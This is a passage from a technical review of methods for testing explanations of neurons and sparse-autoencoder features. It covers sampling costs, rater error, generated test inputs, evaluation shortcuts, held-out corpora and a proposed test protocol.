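where $\bar{a}_i$ is its activation and $\bar{c}_i$ is SigLIP's guess, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. They also added a small constant so that every image had some chance. This rule suits the correlation, which is the average of such products. In the dog example, even with perfect guesses, about 92% of the draws would be black dogs and under 4% would be other dogs. A researcher who mainly wants to know precision should draw more of the other dogs.

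This method needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach a given accuracy. The result held in simulations and in a test with real raters, though that test covered only five neurons.

Raters' mistakes also raised the cost. Raters were wrong about 13% of the time, so most positive labels for a rare concept would be false. If 50 of 50,000 images show a lizard, one rater labeling them all would correctly mark about 43 and wrongly mark about 6,500. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 1%, two raters who both report a lizard raise the probability to only 31%, whereas a majority vote would treat the lizard as certain. Using SigLIP's estimate as the prior cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of five.

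Together, the two savings cut the cost of a study of 1,000 neuron–explanation pairs from an estimated $108,000 to $720. Each pair needed 90 images and two raters. The study compared five explanation methods on 200 neurons from two image models. The best method, which fits its explanations to the whole range of activations, had average correlations of 0.21 and 0.24. Two methods based on large language models scored between 0.09 and 0.17. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute these lower scores partly to the methods' reliance on top images.

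The winning method also uses SigLIP to write its explanations, so the same model helped both produce and score them. Oikarinen and colleagues also report results without SigLIP's prior. The same method still came first, but its lead over the runner-up shrank from 0.03 to 0.02 on one model and from 0.05 to 0.03 on the other. Each average has a standard error of 0.01 to 0.02, so the lead is less certain than the ranking suggests.

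### Writing new test inputs

If a corpus contains too few inputs that fit an explanation, a language model can write more. Puri and colleagues do this for clarity, one of the four scores in FADE. A language model writes texts from the explanation, and clarity is 1 if the feature's activations perfectly separate these texts from random natural passages. Responsiveness measures the same kind of separation between natural passages with and without the concept. The other two scores are purity and faithfulness. Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature makes the model write more about the concept.

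A high score on one measure does not guarantee a high score on another. SAE features of Gemma 2 had higher purity than its neurons (0.69 compared with 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 compared with 0.67). Puri and colleagues suggest that SAE features respond to more specific things, so an explanation has to be more exact to produce texts that activate them. They also found that, in a Llama model, the 10% of neurons whose explanations had the highest simulation scores were only slightly above average in clarity and responsiveness, and below average in purity.

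Low clarity can be the fault of the explanation or of the feature. Sensitivity, Tian and colleagues' measure of how often imitations of a feature's activating examples activate it, isolates the feature, because the language model writes the imitations without seeing an explanation. (When Tian and colleagues added explanations to the prompt, the share fell, apparently because some explanations were too general.)

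For the black-dog feature, imitations of the activating examples would all be black dogs, and sensitivity would be close to 100%. If one dog in five is black, only 20% of inputs written to fit "dog" would activate the feature. High sensitivity with low precision therefore suggests that the explanation is too broad. If both are low, a better description may not exist, because the feature does not activate on many inputs that closely resemble its activating examples.

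Sensitivity averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features activate, and it also appeared in all seven types of SAE in a second collection of 112 SAEs. But the Gemma Scope averages leave out 51% of the features from the smaller SAEs and 79% from the larger ones. In the second collection, excluding features that often failed to activate on their own shortened examples raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. The Gemma Scope averages would probably be much lower if they included all features.

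The human ratings described earlier suggest that the generated passages were fair tests. The raters didn't know where each passage came from. Of the 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature, they rated only one as unrelated to that feature's examples. They also rated all 16 passages written for other features as weakly related or unrelated, so they weren't simply being generous. But with only 24 real activating passages for comparison, the generated ones could still be about 20 percentage points worse.

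The generated passages weren't copies of real examples either. They shared a run of at least five tokens with a real example in 3.1% of comparisons, versus 3.7% for pairs of real examples. But about 30% of the generated passages reached the intended token within the first six tokens, and these failed more often. This may explain three of the eight features that had good interpretability scores but zero sensitivity.

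Generated inputs can't replace natural ones, because a description that is too narrow does well on generated inputs, as the Italian description of the location feature did.

### Negatives that give away the answer

A scorer can also do well without using the explanation. In the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2, Chen found that non-activating passages averaged 3.6 marked tokens and activating passages averaged 1.9. A rule that only counted marks had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models given the explanation and the passage. Using the rule required knowing how many marks the non-activating passages had, but a version that didn't require this still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

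Chen then gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks. The counting rule now did no better than chance, but one language model's score changed by only 0.001, so that model evidently hadn't been counting marks. Chen also didn't find that published rankings of features were wrong. Still, a fuzzing score of 0.84 isn't impressive by itself if a rule that ignores the explanation can score higher.

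Shuffling explanations between features is a simple control, because a scorer that uses the explanation should do badly with one from another feature. When Chen shuffled the explanations, one scorer's average simulation score on passages cut at random positions fell from 0.33 to 0.01.

### What a held-out corpus adds

Researchers should test an explanation on inputs that the explainer wasn't given. These inputs usually come from the same corpus as the explainer's examples. Testing on them catches explanations that fit a few examples by luck, but not explanations that hold throughout that corpus and fail elsewhere.

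Suppose the explainer's photographs came from a breeder who keeps only black Labradors:

| Test photographs | Activating ones that show a dog | Dog photographs that activate the feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New ones from the breeder | 100% | 100% |
| The collection of 10,000 | 100% | 20% |

The explanation "dog" passes in both directions on the breeder's photographs, and it would still pass on a million more of them. *Position* (2026) recommends testing on shifted data, where the proposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts should not. For example, to test whether a feature responds to idioms or to a chatty tone, a researcher would use formal text with idioms and chatty text without them.

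A new corpus is informative only if it contains inputs that fit the explanation or activate the feature. On a collection of furniture photographs, the explanations "dog", "black dog" and "submarine" would all correctly predict that the feature stays inactive. The corpus also must not overlap with the data used to write the explanation. The Pile includes Wikipedia articles and GitHub code, so neither is a fully held-out corpus for an explanation written from the Pile.

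An explanation can score lower on the new corpus just because of sampling noise. As with van der Ben and colleagues' comparison of the Pile and C4, the test needs a second sample of the original corpus as a control.

### A test protocol

For the idiom feature, a test along these lines would cover both directions:

1. Name the target population, such as English articles and conversations but not code. Decide beforehand what counts as an activation and as an idiom. More than 30% of the GPT-2 explanations in the 2023 audit's source data contained the phrase "related to", which two raters could easily interpret differently.
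2. Choose six corpora that cover the population. Write the explanation from three of them, and test it on the other three and on unused documents from the first three.
3. Draw documents at random from each corpus and take one passage from each. Repeat the draw to see how much the results change.
4. For recall, label 100 random activating passages from each corpus, including weak activations.
5. For precision, have a cheap model flag passages that seem to contain idioms, without seeing the activations. Label 100 of these and 100 unflagged ones, weight them by $p/q$, and calculate how many of the real idioms activate the feature. If there are too few, add generated passages and report them separately.
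6. For detection or fuzzing, use both random negatives and near misses, such as someone literally hitting a nail. Give them the same length and pattern of marks as the positives, and repeat the test with shuffled explanations.
7. Report recall and precision for each corpus, along with the number of passages behind them.

With 100 independent, equally weighted passages, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points. Weighted estimates are less precise, and the margin doesn't cover differences between corpora.

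Estimating recall and precision from one draw takes 1,800 labels. At the $0.004 per rating that Oikarinen and colleagues paid, having two raters provide each label would cost about $14 per feature, though passages take longer to judge than photographs. That is affordable for a feature somebody plans to rely on, but testing every feature in an SAE with 16,384 features would cost about $236,000. Testing 200 random features would cost about $2,900 and give a good estimate of how often the SAE's explanations hold, but it wouldn't identify the bad explanations among the untested features.
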